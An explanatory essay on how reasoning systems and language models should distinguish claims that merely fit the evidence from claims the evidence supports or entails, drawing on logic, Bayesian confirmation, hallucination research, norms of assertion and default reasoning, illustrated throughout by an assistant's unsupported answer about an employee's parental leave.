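# Grounded and ungrounded assertions: how reasoning systems should treat claims that fit the evidence but are not supported by it

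## What separates a consistent claim from a supported or an entailed one

A claim is consistent with a body of evidence when the claim and the evidence can all be true together. A claim can be consistent with the evidence even when nothing supports it. Suppose a company gives parental leave to employees with a year's service. Someone asks an automated assistant about Dana, an employee there, and it answers that Dana gets parental leave. The answer is consistent with the policy, but the assistant has no record of how long Dana has worked at the company. The answer follows from the policy if Dana has been there for eighteen months, but the policy rules it out if Dana started last month.

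Logicians and epistemologists were studying claims that fit the evidence but are not supported by it long before computers could make them. The subject now has practical importance because language models (the programs behind chatbots) produce such claims fluently and in the same tone as claims they have good evidence for.

### Two checks

Let K be the evidence (the facts, documents and rules) against which one judges a claim p. K entails p if it is logically impossible for everything in K to be true while p is false. K contradicts p if it is logically impossible for everything in K to be true while p is also true. If everything in K could be true whether p is true or false, K leaves p logically undetermined.

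In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) write the same checks in symbols for a study that relabelled claims about confidentiality agreements. A premise P entails a hypothesis H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes P true and H false. P contradicts H if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable. They label everything else "neutral", their word for undetermined.

For Dana, K starts with two members, the policy and the fact that Dana is an employee. Read the policy as giving leave to employees with a year's service and to nobody else. The checks then come out like this:

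| Evidence set K | Can K be true while Dana gets no leave? | Can K be true while Dana gets leave? | Verdict on "Dana gets parental leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy; Dana is an employee | Yes, if Dana started last month | Yes, if Dana started eighteen months ago | Undetermined |
| The same, plus "Dana has a year's service" | No | Yes | Entailed |
| The policy; Dana is an employee; Dana started last month | Yes | No | Contradicted |

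Without the words "and to nobody else", the policy would cover employees with a year's service and leave the rest open. A Dana hired last month might still get leave under some other rule, so the bottom row would read "undetermined". AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business for an automated checker, contains nearly the same policy without the word "only", yet a claim of leave after three months' service still counts as contradicted. Most people would read the policy as if it said "only", but that is an extra premise, and anyone running the checks strictly has to write it down.

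The test also requires K to be consistent. If two statements in K cannot both be true, no situation makes all of K true, so the answer to both questions is no, and K both entails and contradicts every claim.

The first check applies the ordinary logical account of entailment by searching for a counterexample, a circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. On the model-based account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, an argument is valid when it has no counterexample. A single counterexample, however far-fetched, shows that the premises don't entail the conclusion, so it doesn't matter whether recent starters like Dana are common at the company or very rare.

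Whether a claim is entailed also depends on what counts as a circumstance. The encyclopedia gives the example of Peter, who is Greg's mother's brother's son. If "cousin" keeps its ordinary meaning, it follows that Peter is Greg's cousin. It does not follow on a purely formal test, which looks only at the structure of sentences and lets the meaning of a word like "cousin" vary. For this reason, *Consequences*, a chapter from a logic textbook, treats the definition of entailment as a recipe whose user must supply an account of what the "cases" are. For policies and contracts, it seems sensible to hold ordinary meanings fixed and let the facts vary, though people will disagree about where the meaning of a clause stops and an assumption about it begins.

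### What "undetermined" covers

The undetermined verdict covers situations that call for quite different reactions. The claim about Dana's leave would be undetermined if K contained only the company's parking rules, and it is also undetermined when K contains the leave policy and only the length of service is missing. Wang and colleagues label both kinds of case "neutral". Their example of irrelevance pairs a clause about disclosure to third parties with a claim about keeping confidential information.

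In their example of a missing premise, the gap is easier to overlook because the claim looks like a paraphrase of the evidence. Under one clause, the recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. That follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause doesn't establish that it does. A reader who spots the gap knows to check the agreement for a stated purpose, as a reader of the leave policy knows to look for a start date.

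Evidence can also make a claim probable without proving it. If we added to K a staffing report showing that nine in ten employees have been with the company for over a year, the claim that Dana gets leave would have some support. It would still be undetermined, because K would still allow a situation in which she gets none.

Philosophers have an exact definition of this kind of backing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), evidence e supports a hypothesis h, relative to background knowledge k, when

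P(h | e ∧ k) > P(h | k),

that is, when h is more probable given the evidence and the background than given the background alone. If the two probabilities are equal the evidence is neutral, and if the first is lower the evidence counts against h. The staffing report supports the claim about Dana for anyone who had put the chance of a year's service below 90%. A note that most of Dana's team joined last month would count against it, and the claim would still be undetermined.

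This is support as *raised* probability, which people often confuse with *high* probability. The chapter *Consequences* uses the second notion when it describes premises as supporting a conclusion that is probably true if they are. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a rare disease. Suppose one person in 1,000 has it, and a test catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%. The result supports the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is still very probably wrong. Raised probability is the better notion for asking whether a piece of evidence counts in favor of a claim, while high probability matters more when deciding whether to believe it. Entailment is the limiting case of both, since a claim entailed by the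 evidence must be true if the evidence is.

The original K supports the claim that Dana gets parental leave if the comparison is with a stranger, because an employee is likelier to get the company's leave than someone who doesn't work there. This is why the definition includes k for background. Once the background includes the policy and Dana's job, the only open question is whether Dana has a year's service. K leaves that undetermined and contains nothing in its favour, so "Dana has a year's service" is unsupported. The claim about leave is true only if Dana has that service, and false otherwise, so it is unsupported too. An assistant that answers "Dana gets parental leave" has made a silent assumption that Dana has a year's service.

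### Support and truth

Whether K supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that summarise BBC news articles in a single sentence. One article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, and one system's summary placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, but it does not appear in the article, so the article does not support the claim.

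An entailed claim can still be false, because entailment guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true. Suppose a clerk typed the wrong year into Dana's personnel file, which now shows three years' service although Dana started last month. The policy and the file together entail that Dana gets leave, but Dana is not entitled to it. Logicians would call this argument valid but not sound, since a sound argument must be valid and have true premises.

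In the BBC study, trained annotators judged summaries of 500 articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of them. Over 90% of the material that the systems had brought in from outside the article was wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, instead describes such additions as often accurate. The systems of 2020 were tiny by present standards, so their error rate is a poor guide to current models, but it does show that fitting the source smoothly is very weak evidence that a claim is true.

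### Which evidence set?

The year 2016 most likely came from the system's training. A language model is a program that predicts text. In training, a computer runs it over an enormous quantity of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Whatever it can reproduce about London elections is in the parameters, whereas an article or a leave policy is part of the prompt, the text that the model has to continue.

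A language model's answer can therefore be judged against at least two evidence sets, the training data and the prompt, and often a third, the facts of the world. The verdict can depend on which set is used. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should specify its reference source, how much of that source the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

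Likewise, if Dana's professional profile, including the start date, were in the training data, that data might support the claim about leave well even though the policy in the prompt does not. A personnel department that wants answers based on its own records should treat the claim as unsupported, but a curious friend of Dana's might not care where the support comes from.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

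Researchers call a model's unfounded output "hallucination" and usually divide it into two kinds. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither supported nor contradicted by the source, and it may well be true. If K is the source, "intrinsic" matches "contradicted" exactly.

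"Extrinsic" matches "undetermined" less neatly. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) defines extrinsic output as output that the sources neither entail nor contradict, which is exactly the undetermined class, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) calls it "under-determined". Ji and colleagues use "support" in place of "entail", which picks out a smaller class if probable claims count as supported. One of their own examples is undetermined but, by the raised-probability test, slightly supported. The source is an article reporting that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and the summary says that China has started them. Ji and colleagues find no evidence for this in the source, but the article does make it a little more probable, since trials that have started somewhere may have started in China.

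Other papers define intrinsic and extrinsic differently, so the same sentence can change category between papers. If the source contains only the policy and Dana's employment, "Dana gets parental leave" is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. Maynez and colleagues, who drew the distinction earlier, call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it does not draw on the document. They count "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because the article mentions Khan but does not confirm that he had been mayor. The claim about Dana would presumably be intrinsic too, since the source mentions both Dana and parental leave, even though nothing in it contradicts the claim.

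The older definitions also assume a single explicit source, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, and people now ask models many questions without providing one. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore redefine extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the input or isn't supported by it. Under these definitions the claim about Dana is again intrinsic, this time because the input doesn't support it. But they also describe extrinsic output as something the input can neither support nor refute, so claims like this one fit both categories.

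Under other definitions, the claim may not be a hallucination. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to the chosen reference, and say that claims that cannot be evaluated should be marked as unknown. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for reserving the word for confident errors, which would exclude a wrong answer that openly expresses doubt. Under their definition, one would need to know Dana's start date to judge the claim. They also examined 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error, so a hallucination rate means little unless one knows which definition was used.

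The broad definition counts an output as a hallucination if it contradicts its evidence set or asserts something the set does not support. One practical advantage over the narrow definitions is that a reader can apply it to the assistant's answer using only the policy, without knowing when Dana was hired.

### Three responses

Someone who finds an unsupported claim in an answer, or is about to assert one, has three main options besides letting it stand. They can label the claim, keeping it but marking its status, as in "Dana gets parental leave, assuming a year's service". They can question it by looking for the missing premise, either by asking Dana for a start date or by looking one up. Or they can withhold it by declining to answer or deleting the sentence from a draft.

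## How probable an unsupported claim is, and whether it may be asserted

Whether to label, question or withhold the claim about Dana depends partly on how likely it is to be true, which the lack of evidence about Dana does not settle. Suppose 70% of the company's employees have a year's service. Someone whose only relevant knowledge is this figure, the policy and Dana's job should give "Dana gets parental leave" a probability of 0.7. If the 70% figure counts as background, K contains nothing that raises the probability further, so the claim is still unsupported, although it is more likely to be true than false.

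Extra details can reverse that. Suppose the assistant answers that Dana gets parental leave and has arranged to start it in March, and that only one in five of the employees who qualify has made such an arrangement. The probability that both parts are true is

P(A ∧ B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

The longer answer sounds better informed than the short one, but it is probably wrong. Adding a detail can never make a claim more probable, and a claim with many details can be improbable even when each detail is very likely. *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2021) describes a gala to which 98 guests have accepted invitations. If each guest is 99% likely to come, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will come is 37%.

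### Why 0.5 is a poor default

The principle of indifference is the rule that, without relevant evidence, probability should be spread equally over the possibilities. It works well for dice, where the six faces provide an obvious list of possibilities. Without the 70% figure, someone might apply the rule to the claim about Dana and give it a probability of 0.5, since it must be either true or false and nothing favours either side.

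If we treat the listed possibilities as equally likely, the probability of most claims depends on how we draw up the list. If the possibilities are "under a year" and "a year or more", Dana has a 1/2 chance of qualifying. If they are "under a year", "one to five years" and "over five years", the chance is 2/3, though nobody has learned anything new about Dana. Giving 0.5 to every unknown claim is worse, because the probabilities can be inconsistent. At most one of "Dana started in January", "Dana started in February" and "Dana started in March" is true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but this rule makes them add up to 1.5.

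With continuous quantities, there may be no natural list of possibilities over which to spread the probability evenly. In a well-known puzzle, a glass holds a mixture of wine and water, with at least a third as much wine as water and at most three times as much. The probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water is 5/8 if we spread probability evenly over the ratio of wine to water, but 15/16 if we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine. Both ratios describe the same glass, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer either. A range, or no number at all, often describes this kind of ignorance better than 0.5.

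### Probability and weight

Even a well-founded probability of 0.7 doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), therefore distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it, which is roughly how much relevant evidence a reasoner has. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* gives the example of a weather report that forecasts a still day tomorrow. The report lowers the probability of wind, but people who hear it know more about tomorrow's wind than they did before.

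Suppose we learn that Dana works in the call centre, where only 45% of the staff have a year's service. The probability that Dana has a year's service drops from 0.7 to 0.45. Then we learn that Dana trains new recruits, which raises it back to 0.7. The probability is the same as at the start, but it is now based on facts about Dana as well as on a company-wide average.

Calling a claim unsupported is more a comment on the weight of the evidence than on the claim's probability. That weight also bears on whether to look further before answering. When the only evidence is a company-wide average, a single line in a personnel file could move the probability from 0.7 to nearly 0 or nearly 1.

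Keynes thought people could compare weights only in a restricted class of cases, so there is no general scale on which to report them. His claim that relevant evidence always adds weight is also open to doubt. For example, someone might discover that the company absorbed a rival last year under service rules that nobody can now find. They have learned something relevant, but may reasonably feel less well informed than before.

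### When a failed search counts against a claim

Suppose someone looks for a record of Dana's service and finds none. How much this matters depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the claim were true. Let p be the probability of the claim before the search, and d the probability that the search finds evidence if the claim is true. Assume that it never turns up such evidence if the claim is false. The search then fails with probability 1 − d if the claim is true, and always fails if it is false. By Bayes' theorem,

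P(claim | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.8, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. With d = 0.05 it is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5), or about 0.49, barely below the starting 0.5. So an empty result is strong evidence against the claim only if the search was thorough. If we start from the company-wide 0.7, an empty result with d = 0.8 lowers the probability of the claim about Dana to about 0.32. If the database was down and the search never ran, d is 0 and the probability stays at 0.7. A message that reads only "no record found" does not distinguish these cases.

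Real searches also produce false positives, such as the file of another employee called Dana. If the search returns a false positive with probability f when the claim is false, a failed search counts against the claim only if d is greater than f.

People sometimes treat missing evidence as support. In 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because a hidden fifth column might be waiting to strike. An essay on the website Read the Sequences rejects this argument on Bayesian grounds. An absence of sabotage is more likely if there is no fifth column, even though a fifth column might delay its sabotage, so the absence was weak evidence against Warren's hypothesis. In general, if finding a piece of evidence would raise the probability of a claim, looking for it and failing to find it must lower that probability.

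Bertrand Russell's teapot is the standard example of a claim that nobody can disprove. In his 1952 essay *Is There a God?*, Russell imagined someone asserting that a china teapot orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to see. He argued that our inability to disprove this claim gives us no reason to believe it. In the formula, d is almost 0 for telescopes, so their failure to find the teapot barely changes the claim's probability. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.5 before the search would still give it a probability close to 0.5 afterward.

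The teapot claim has a tiny probability for other reasons. People make teapots on Earth, and one could reach that orbit only if somebody launched it. A launch would probably leave records, and nobody has found any, which is a failed search with a high d. The claim also requires several unlikely details to be true together. Someone without access to the personnel file can disprove neither the claim about Dana's year of service nor the teapot claim, but the first has a probability of 0.7 and the second has a probability close to 0.

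### Claims that fit together

An answer can look well supported because its parts fit each other. Suppose the assistant says that Dana joined in 2022, has finished the probationary period and gets parental leave. Each statement makes the others more likely, but K supports none of them. Philosophers call this mutual fit coherence, and have debated whether it can justify claims that have no other support.

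The usual test case comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered several unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Lewis argued that their agreement can make the story very probable, because independent liars have so many false stories to choose from that they would be unlikely to tell the same one. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives a numerical version with ten equally likely suspects. Before anyone testifies, the probability that one of them, Smith, is guilty is 0.1.

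Suppose each witness names the real culprit 8 times in 17 and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random, naming each of them 1 time in 17. Such a witness is wrong more often than right, but is eight times as likely to name Smith if Smith is guilty as if someone else is. The testimony therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds of Smith's guilt start at 1 to 9. One witness who names Smith raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of about 0.47, and a second raises them to 64 to 9, or about 0.88.

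Now suppose the witnesses know nothing and each draws a name from a hat. Each names Smith one time in ten whether or not Smith is guilty, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If both happen to name Smith, they agree as fully as before, but the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1.

Lewis accepted this limit and held that agreement achieves nothing if the reports have no initial credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, claiming that independence alone was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sketches the proof against BonJour that Erik Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, helped to establish. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two reports. If a report has no credibility of its own, then P(A | E₁) = P(A), and by Bayes' theorem the report is equally likely whether A is true or false. The same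 goes for E₂. Independence means that we can multiply the two likelihoods, and the products are again equal. Hence

P(A | E₁ ∧ E₂) = P(A).

Defenders of coherence have attacked the premises. William Roche suggests that by a report without credibility BonJour meant one that leaves the claim at a probability of 0.5. But a report that took Smith from 0.1 to 0.5 would have a likelihood ratio of 9, which is better evidence than either of the witnesses above could give, so here too a probability of 0.5 does not represent ignorance. Michael Huemer, who had earlier published a proof against BonJour, later proposed different definitions of independence and lack of credibility, under which agreement can raise the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he did not show that it must. Ted Poston, who defends a coherence theory, also thinks the data need some initial probability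 before coherence can raise it, according to Syndicate's 2016 symposium on his book *Reason and Explanation*.

The proof concerns independent reports, and the assistant's three statements about Dana are not independent reports. If Smith's second accuser only repeats the first, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.47. Likewise, if the assistant guessed that Dana joined in 2022 and built the other statements on that guess, their fit with it does not make it more probable. A rival story in which Dana joined last month, is still on probation and gets no leave is equally coherent.

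### Clifford and James on belief without evidence

A probability of 0.7 does not by itself settle whether anyone may believe or assert a claim. The mathematician William Clifford gave the strictest classic answer about belief in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), where he concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." In his example, a shipowner suspects that an old ship needs repairs, talks himself out of the suspicion without having the ship inspected, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford argues that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe it was safe.

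Evidentialists now defend a related but less moralistic view, that a person's evidence alone determines what that person is justified in believing. On that view, someone with the company-wide figure is justified in believing that Dana probably gets leave, but not that Dana does.

The philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we want to gain true beliefs as well as avoid false ones, and that Clifford's rule serves only the second aim. A person who refuses to believe anything without proof will miss some truths. James defended belief ahead of the evidence only where the evidence cannot decide the question and the choice is live, momentous and impossible to avoid. Religious faith was his main example. He also thought that trusting someone before there is proof of their goodwill can help to create it.

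The claim about Dana meets almost none of these conditions. A start date would settle it, the assistant can wait for one, and believing the claim won't change Dana's length of service. James's argument is a good reason to reject Clifford's "always", but it doesn't justify guessing at facts the assistant could look up.

### What a speaker needs in order to assert something

Assertion raises a further issue because other people rely on what a speaker tells them. The most discussed proposal is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, under which one must assert p only if one knows p. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson compares this norm to the rules of chess, which make chess the game it is. A speaker who asserts without knowing is like someone who gives an order without the authority to do so.

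Williamson draws much of his evidence from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to an assertion, even if the speaker never mentioned knowledge. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. Suppose you hold one ticket in a huge lottery that has been drawn, but neither of us has heard the result. It seems wrong for me to tell you flatly "Your ticket did not win", however likely that is. If that is right, a high probability is not enough to justify an assertion, let alone a probability of 0.7.

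Critics answer that other norms explain these facts equally well. "Are you sure?" is also a natural challenge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its article on assertion, and by the same reasoning it would show that speakers need certainty. The main candidates differ over a speaker who has only the company-wide figure, says flatly that Dana gets parental leave, and happens to be right:

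| Norm | Assert p only if | Verdict on the lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (Jason Stanley) | p is certain on your evidence | Improper |
| Knowledge (Williamson) | you know p | Improper |
| Truth (Matthew Weiner) | p is true | Proper |
| Justification (Jennifer Lackey, Igor Douven) | it is reasonable for you to believe p | Improper, if 70% is too weak a reason |
| Belief (Kent Bach) | you believe p | Proper, if you believe it |

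The truth norm seems too lenient because it permits a lucky guess that could just as easily have been wrong. Its defenders reply that a lucky assertion follows the rule but deserves no credit. The norm also seems too strict when a speaker is unlucky. Suppose you say that you have a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just stolen it. Your assertion is improper under both the truth and knowledge norms, though most people would find nothing to criticise in it.

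Psychologists and philosophers have tested such cases on the public, with conflicting results. In a 2013 study by John Turri, a watch collector called Maria wrongly believes that she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. Most participants said that she should not tell a friend that she has it, which favours norms that require truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel objected that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that asking what she "should" say differs from asking what she may say. When they changed both the story and the question, most people found the false but justified assertion acceptable. Markus Kneer reached a similar result, and also found that people do not consider a hunch enough to justify an assertion. The later studies favour a norm that requires justification over one that requires knowledge, though the dispute continues.

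Mandelkern and Dorst go further and argue that speakers may often assert things for which they have only weak evidence. Asked what John will bring for dinner, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", though he thinks it only 55% likely. Someone predicts that Claire, who holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, will win. Both remarks sound normal, even though the second has only a 25% chance of being true. They argue that speakers trade accuracy against informativeness, and that how much accuracy they need depends on the context.

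Asserting the claim about Dana seems worse than asserting either of these, even though it is more probable. In the dinner and lottery conversations, everyone realises that the speaker is making a prediction, whereas an employee who asks the company's assistant about leave will normally suppose that it has checked the records. The stakes also differ. Defenders of context-sensitive norms point out that "There is no cheese in this curry" needs better grounds if the guest has a dangerous allergy than if the guest dislikes cheese. A colleague speculating over lunch might not be faulted for saying "Dana gets parental leave", but the same sentence from the assistant could lead Dana to turn down other arrangements.

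Another way to describe the error comes from Robert Brandom, who argues that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it against legitimate challenges and permits listeners to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. If asked "How do you know?", the assistant could only cite an average. Asserting "Dana gets parental leave if Dana has a year's service" is a smaller commitment, and the policy alone is enough to defend it.

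### Why some claims need no evidence

If every claim needed evidence, and that evidence needed further evidence, nobody could finish justifying anything. Ancient sceptics turned this regress into a trilemma, in which a chain of reasons goes on for ever, returns to a claim it has already used, or stops at a claim with no further reason. Klein defends the endless chain in *Infinitism*, but most philosophers have thought that finite people cannot complete one. Coherence theorists reject the idea of a chain and hold that whole systems of belief are justified together, which brings back the problem of the witnesses with no credibility. The remaining option is to stop at some claim, and the sceptic asks what could entitle anyone to do so.

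Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, rejects the assumption behind the sceptical arguments that a warrant to accept a claim must consist of evidence for its truth, and proposes a second kind of warrant called entitlement. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, defines entitlement as a warrant that gives a person reason to accept a claim without evidence and without any achievement like seeing or remembering that the claim is true. Acceptance here means trust rather than belief. Wright calls the claims in question cornerstones, and examples are that there is a material world and that our senses generally work. Evidence about particular objects counts as evidence only if we already accept these cornerstones.

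There are two well-known worries about this. One, which Moretti and Wright (2022) discuss in *Epistemic Entitlement, Epistemic Risk and Leaching*, is that if the foundations are insecure, so is everything built on them. If I merely take it for granted that my eyes work, perhaps I am merely taking for granted whatever they show me. The opposite worry, which *On Epistemic Alchemy* presses, is that mere trust turns too easily into justified belief. I trust my eyes and see that a wall is red, so I infer that it isn't a white wall under a red lamp. I now seem to have a justification for something I had only taken on trust.

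Brandom and Michael Williams respond to the regress with a "default and challenge" structure for discussion, in which no one has to justify a claim until somebody offers a reason to doubt it. Heyndels (2019) gives two of Brandom's examples of such claims, "There have been black dogs" and "I have ten fingers". For Williams, a proper challenge must point to a reasonable and relevant way in which the claim might be wrong, so a sceptic cannot simply keep asking "why?".

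Cìntora (2011), in *Brief commentary on Michael Williams' Criticism of Agrippan Scepticism*, objects that default entitlements are just unjustified dogmas, and that a community could protect any belief by dismissing every challenge to it as unreasonable. He adds that people ordinarily suspend judgement when there is no evidence on either side. He supports this with a case from Wright, in which you take part in a trial of a drug that inverts colour vision. Half the participants have received the drug and half a placebo, and you don't know which you received. A wall looks red to you. You have no more reason to think that your colour vision is faulty than that it is working, but the wall's looking red no longer gives you any reason to believe that it is red. Cìntora asks why having no evidence about your eyesight should leave you better off than having evenly balanced evidence.

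That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a general theory of default entitlement. The claim about Dana is easier because we already know a reasonable and relevant way it could be wrong, since three in ten employees lack the service that the policy requires. On Williams's own terms, this is a proper challenge to "Dana has a year's service" as soon as someone uses the claim to grant leave. A company could declare that its assistant may presume a year's service for everyone, but this new rule for handling requests would give no reason to think that Dana had worked there for a year.

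The regress argument shows at most that some claims must stand without evidence, not that any given claim may. Poston, whose theory lets a belief count in its own favour when there is no evidence on either side, gives the reliability of memory and of induction as examples. In the Syndicate symposium, Ian Schnee objects that where there is no evidence for or against p, there is none for or against its denial either, so someone who believed the denial would be equally justified. The objection applies even to Poston's examples, but there is at least a special reason for accepting those without evidence, since any test of memory would itself rely on memory. Dana's start date can be checked in the personnel file without first assuming what it is.

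## How logic-based systems admit, record and withdraw assumptions

If a company lets its assistant assume that every employee has a year's service, the assistant needs a way to drop that assumption about Dana when it learns Dana's start date. Programs that reason from stored facts and rules have always faced this problem, because hardly any database is complete. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers developed several formal methods for making assumptions, recording what depends on them and withdrawing them.

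### What a missing fact means

Suppose an airline's timetable lists no direct flight from Vancouver to New York. If the evidence set is just the list of flights, the claim that such a flight exists is undetermined, since every entry could be correct even if the compiler had left one out. Most people would still conclude that the airline doesn't fly that route.

Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) distinguished these two readings. Under the open-world assumption, a program treats a claim as false only if the database entails its negation. Under the closed-world assumption, "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". The program adds ¬P(c) to the database K for every basic claim P(c) that K does not entail. A basic claim states that a named thing has some property, or that named things stand in some relation.

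The closed-world assumption greatly reduces the number of facts a database must state. An airline that serves 100 cities has 9,900 possible direct routes, counting each direction separately, and most have no flight. Reiter's example has four teachers and three students. Four facts record who teaches whom, and under the open-world assumption the database needs eight more to record who does not teach whom.

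This works only if the list is complete. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter describes a case in which nobody knows whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago. The database has no entry for the route, so a program that makes the closed-world assumption concludes that there is no flight. The assumption amounts to setting d = 1 in the formula for failed searches, where d is the chance that a search would find the fact if it were true.

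When nothing is known about Dana's service, the closed-world result depends on what the database designer chose to store. If the database lists employees with a year's service and Dana is not on the list, the conclusion is that Dana lacks the service and gets no leave. If it lists new starters instead, and Dana is not on that list either, the conclusion is that Dana has a year's service and gets leave.

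A database that stores both kinds of fact can run into outright contradiction. Let p be "Dana is a new starter" and q be "Dana has a year's service". Suppose the database has no entry for either, but does contain the rule that every employee is one or the other. It then entails p ∨ q, but neither p nor q alone. The closed-world assumption adds ¬p because p is not provable, and ¬q because q is not provable. The result is

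{p ∨ q, ¬p, ¬q},

which is inconsistent and so entails every claim. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent Horn database, where each rule has at most one positive conclusion, as in "if x is an employee and x has a year's service, then x gets leave". The rule "every employee is a new starter or has a year's service" has two. A later version, the generalized closed-world assumption, leaves both p and q open in such a case.

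### A value for "told nothing"

The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed in 1977 that a question-answering computer should have a separate answer for claims it has no information about. Belnap's computer receives reports from several sources and gives each basic claim one of four values. The claim is True if some source has asserted it and none has denied it, False if some source has denied it and none has asserted it, Both if it has been asserted and denied, and None if no source has done either.

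If the computer has no report on Dana's service, it assigns the value None to "Dana has a year's service". If the personnel file then records the statement as true and the payroll system records it as false, the value becomes Both. In Belnap's logic a contradiction does not entail every statement, so the conflict over Dana's service does not affect the computer's answers about other employees.

A claim has the value None when no source has reported it as true or false. The claim can still follow from other reports, so None is not quite the same as undetermined. The four values also cannot by themselves represent the report that Dana is a new starter or has a year's service. If each half has the value None, the truth tables give None to the whole, and the information in the report is lost. Belnap therefore let the computer keep several alternative assignments of values, here one in which Dana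 is a new starter and another in which Dana has a year's service.

The scheme assumes that each source reports a claim only as true or false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* points out, sources that are Belnap computers themselves can also report Both or None. If one computer reports True and another reports Both, a central server that recorded only Both would lose the fact that the first had found no conflict. Recording every combination takes 16 values, and a computer that collects reports from such servers would need 65,536.

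Language models are also inconsistent and incomplete sources. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) therefore proposes a Belnap computer that gets its information from a language model's judgments of whether statements are true.

### Default rules

None is an honest answer about Dana's service, but it does not let the assistant process the request. A default rule does, by licensing an assumption under stated conditions. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed a logic for such rules and described their conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. The rule for Dana is

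employee(x) : service(x) / service(x).

We conclude that an employee x has a year's service if that is consistent with everything else we conclude.

An ordinary rule with a list of exceptions would not allow the same conclusion. Suppose the rule was that employees have a year's service unless they are new starters, have returned from a career break or came from an agency. To apply it to Dana, a program would first have to prove that none of the exceptions held, and it lacks the information to do so. Reiter makes the same point with the rule that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on. A program told only that Tweety is a bird can't use that rule to conclude that Tweety flies.

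The word "consistent" makes the default rule circular, because the conclusions we can draw depend on which assumptions are consistent with those same conclusions. Reiter solves this by guessing the whole set of conclusions, E, and then checking the guess by rebuilding E from the facts. The lecture notes *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* give the construction in stages. Stage 0 contains only the facts. Each later stage contains everything that follows logically from the stage before, together with the conclusion of any default whose precondition appears in that earlier stage and whose assumption E does not contradict. If the stages together produce exactly E, the guess is correct, and E is called an extension.

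In this example, the facts are that Dana is an employee, that all employees with a year's service get parental leave and nobody else does, and that anyone who started last month lacks a year's service. The initial guess is that E contains "Dana has a year's service", "Dana gets parental leave" and everything else that follows from these and the facts.

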